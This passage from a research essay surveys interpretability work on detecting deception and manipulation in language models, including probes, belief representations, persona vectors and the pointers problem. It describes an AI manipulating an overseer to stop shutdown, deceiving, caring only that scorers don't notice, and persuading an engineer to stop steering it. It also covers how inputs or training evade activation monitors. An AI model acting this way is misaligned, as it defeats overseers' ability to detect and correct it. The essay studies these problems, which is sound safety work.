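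Deception has received the most attention. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues trained probes on simple cases where they had told a model to be honest or dishonest. They then tested the probes on more realistic cases, such as a model hiding its insider trading from its employers. With the threshold set to wrongly flag 1% of ordinary conversations, the best probe caught 95–99% of the deceptive replies. The probe generalised impressively, though the researchers don't consider it good enough for a reliable defence.

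*Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of lies, with more than 70,000 examples from four models. The detection methods tested on it, including a probe, consistently missed some kinds of lie, especially those that a reader couldn't identify from the conversation alone. Looking inside the model would be most useful in these cases.

A perfect lie detector would still miss an AI that stops its overseer from pressing the button by telling her true facts chosen to frighten her. To recognise that as manipulation, one needs to know what the AI expects her to believe and why it wants her to believe it. There is good evidence that language models represent what others believe. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, could read from a model's activations whether a character in a story had a true or false belief, and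 could change the model's answers about the character by altering those activations. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) traced part of the mechanism in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*. In their stories, two characters each fill a container, and one might not see what the other does. The model links each character to a container and its contents, and later retrieves those links to work out what each character believes.

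There is less evidence about manipulation itself. *Persona Vectors* (2025), by Chen, Arditi and colleagues, finds directions for character traits from written descriptions of them. One trait is "evil", whose description includes wanting to manipulate people. A direction found this way might detect malicious manipulation, but it could easily miss an AI that manipulates its overseer for what it considers her own good. In their 2026 experiments on harmful manipulation, Akbulut and colleagues assessed the model's words and their effects, not its internal concepts. Researchers have studied consent much less than deception.

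### What a language model learns from people

These language models all learned from text that people wrote. People often write about lies, blackmail and broken promises, so a model that predicts their writing has to learn how they use those words. It would have to do so even if the concepts corresponded to nothing outside human habits. For example, a language model can describe what a Scorpio is supposed to be like. If a probe found a direction for Scorpios, it would show that people write about star signs, not that birth dates shape character.

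The main difficulty in using language models to decide between the two theses about persistence is that both predict the same result. A model should contain the concept of manipulation if it is natural, but also if it is a human construct, because the construct appears throughout the training data. Finding a direction that represents manipulation therefore hardly favours either thesis. Failing to find one would be more informative. If a model trained on so much text about manipulation had no simple representation of it, that would be evidence that the concept is a loose collection of features.

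The confound matters less for some practical purposes. If an engineer wants today's models to understand what their users mean by manipulation, it helps that the models learned the concept from users. She should worry about later AIs if they learn more from their own experiments, or from dealing with other AIs, than from human writing, because their evidence would come increasingly from sources that don't already contain human concepts.

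A better test would train agents from scratch, without human data, as AlphaZero was, but in an environment where they have to trade, make agreements and tell one another things that may be false. If variables resembling consent and deception appeared in many such agents with different designs and aims, they couldn't have come from human text. Researchers would still have to keep these concepts out of the environment's rules, so they couldn't, for instance, give the agents a button marked "agree".

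Wentworth has warned against applying his theory directly to language models, saying that anyone who tries is probably very deeply confused about natural abstractions, language and agency. He would rather work out the basic theory of agency before looking for applications. One mathematical reason for caution is that whether something is a natural latent depends on the observables, and a language model's observables are pieces of text. A latent that explains why two paragraphs about a hospital resemble each other may not explain what happened to the patient.

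### The pointers problem

Even if researchers overcame all of this and found a direction in an AI's activations that matched the human concept of manipulation, they would still have to make the AI's goals refer to it. Wentworth calls this the pointers problem in a 2020 essay of that name. He argues that people's values are about latent variables in their own world models, such as whether a friend is happy. To give an AI such a value, we have to specify which variable in its world model corresponds to the one in ours, and then make the AI care about that variable.

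The obvious way to use the direction in training is to lower the AI's score whenever its activations indicate manipulation. But the AI can then keep its score high by influencing people in ways that the direction doesn't register, the same weakness that Soares and colleagues saw in penalties for deception. In *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*, Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2024) searched for inputs that would evade such monitors. They reduced the share of harmful requests that one probe caught from 100% to zero, while the model still complied with about 90% of them. People did the searching in that experiment, but training against a probe could push the AI itself to find ways around it.

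Several variables may also fit equally well. The AI's world model could contain one variable for whether it is manipulating the overseer, another for whether she would call it manipulation if she found out, and a third for whether the people who score its answers will mark it as manipulation. In training, all three may nearly always agree, just as the coin in CoinRun was always at the right-hand end of the level. They differ when the AI can manipulate someone without anyone noticing. An AI whose goal refers to the third variable will then only make sure that the scorers don't notice.

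An engineer can steer a model by adding the corrigibility direction every time it answers, which can change what it says without changing its goals. This seems to avoid the problem because steering doesn't rely on the model's goals, but she has to keep adding the direction, and it has to keep representing the same concept as the model learns. If the AI has some other goal and is capable enough to understand what she is doing, it also has a reason to persuade her to stop.
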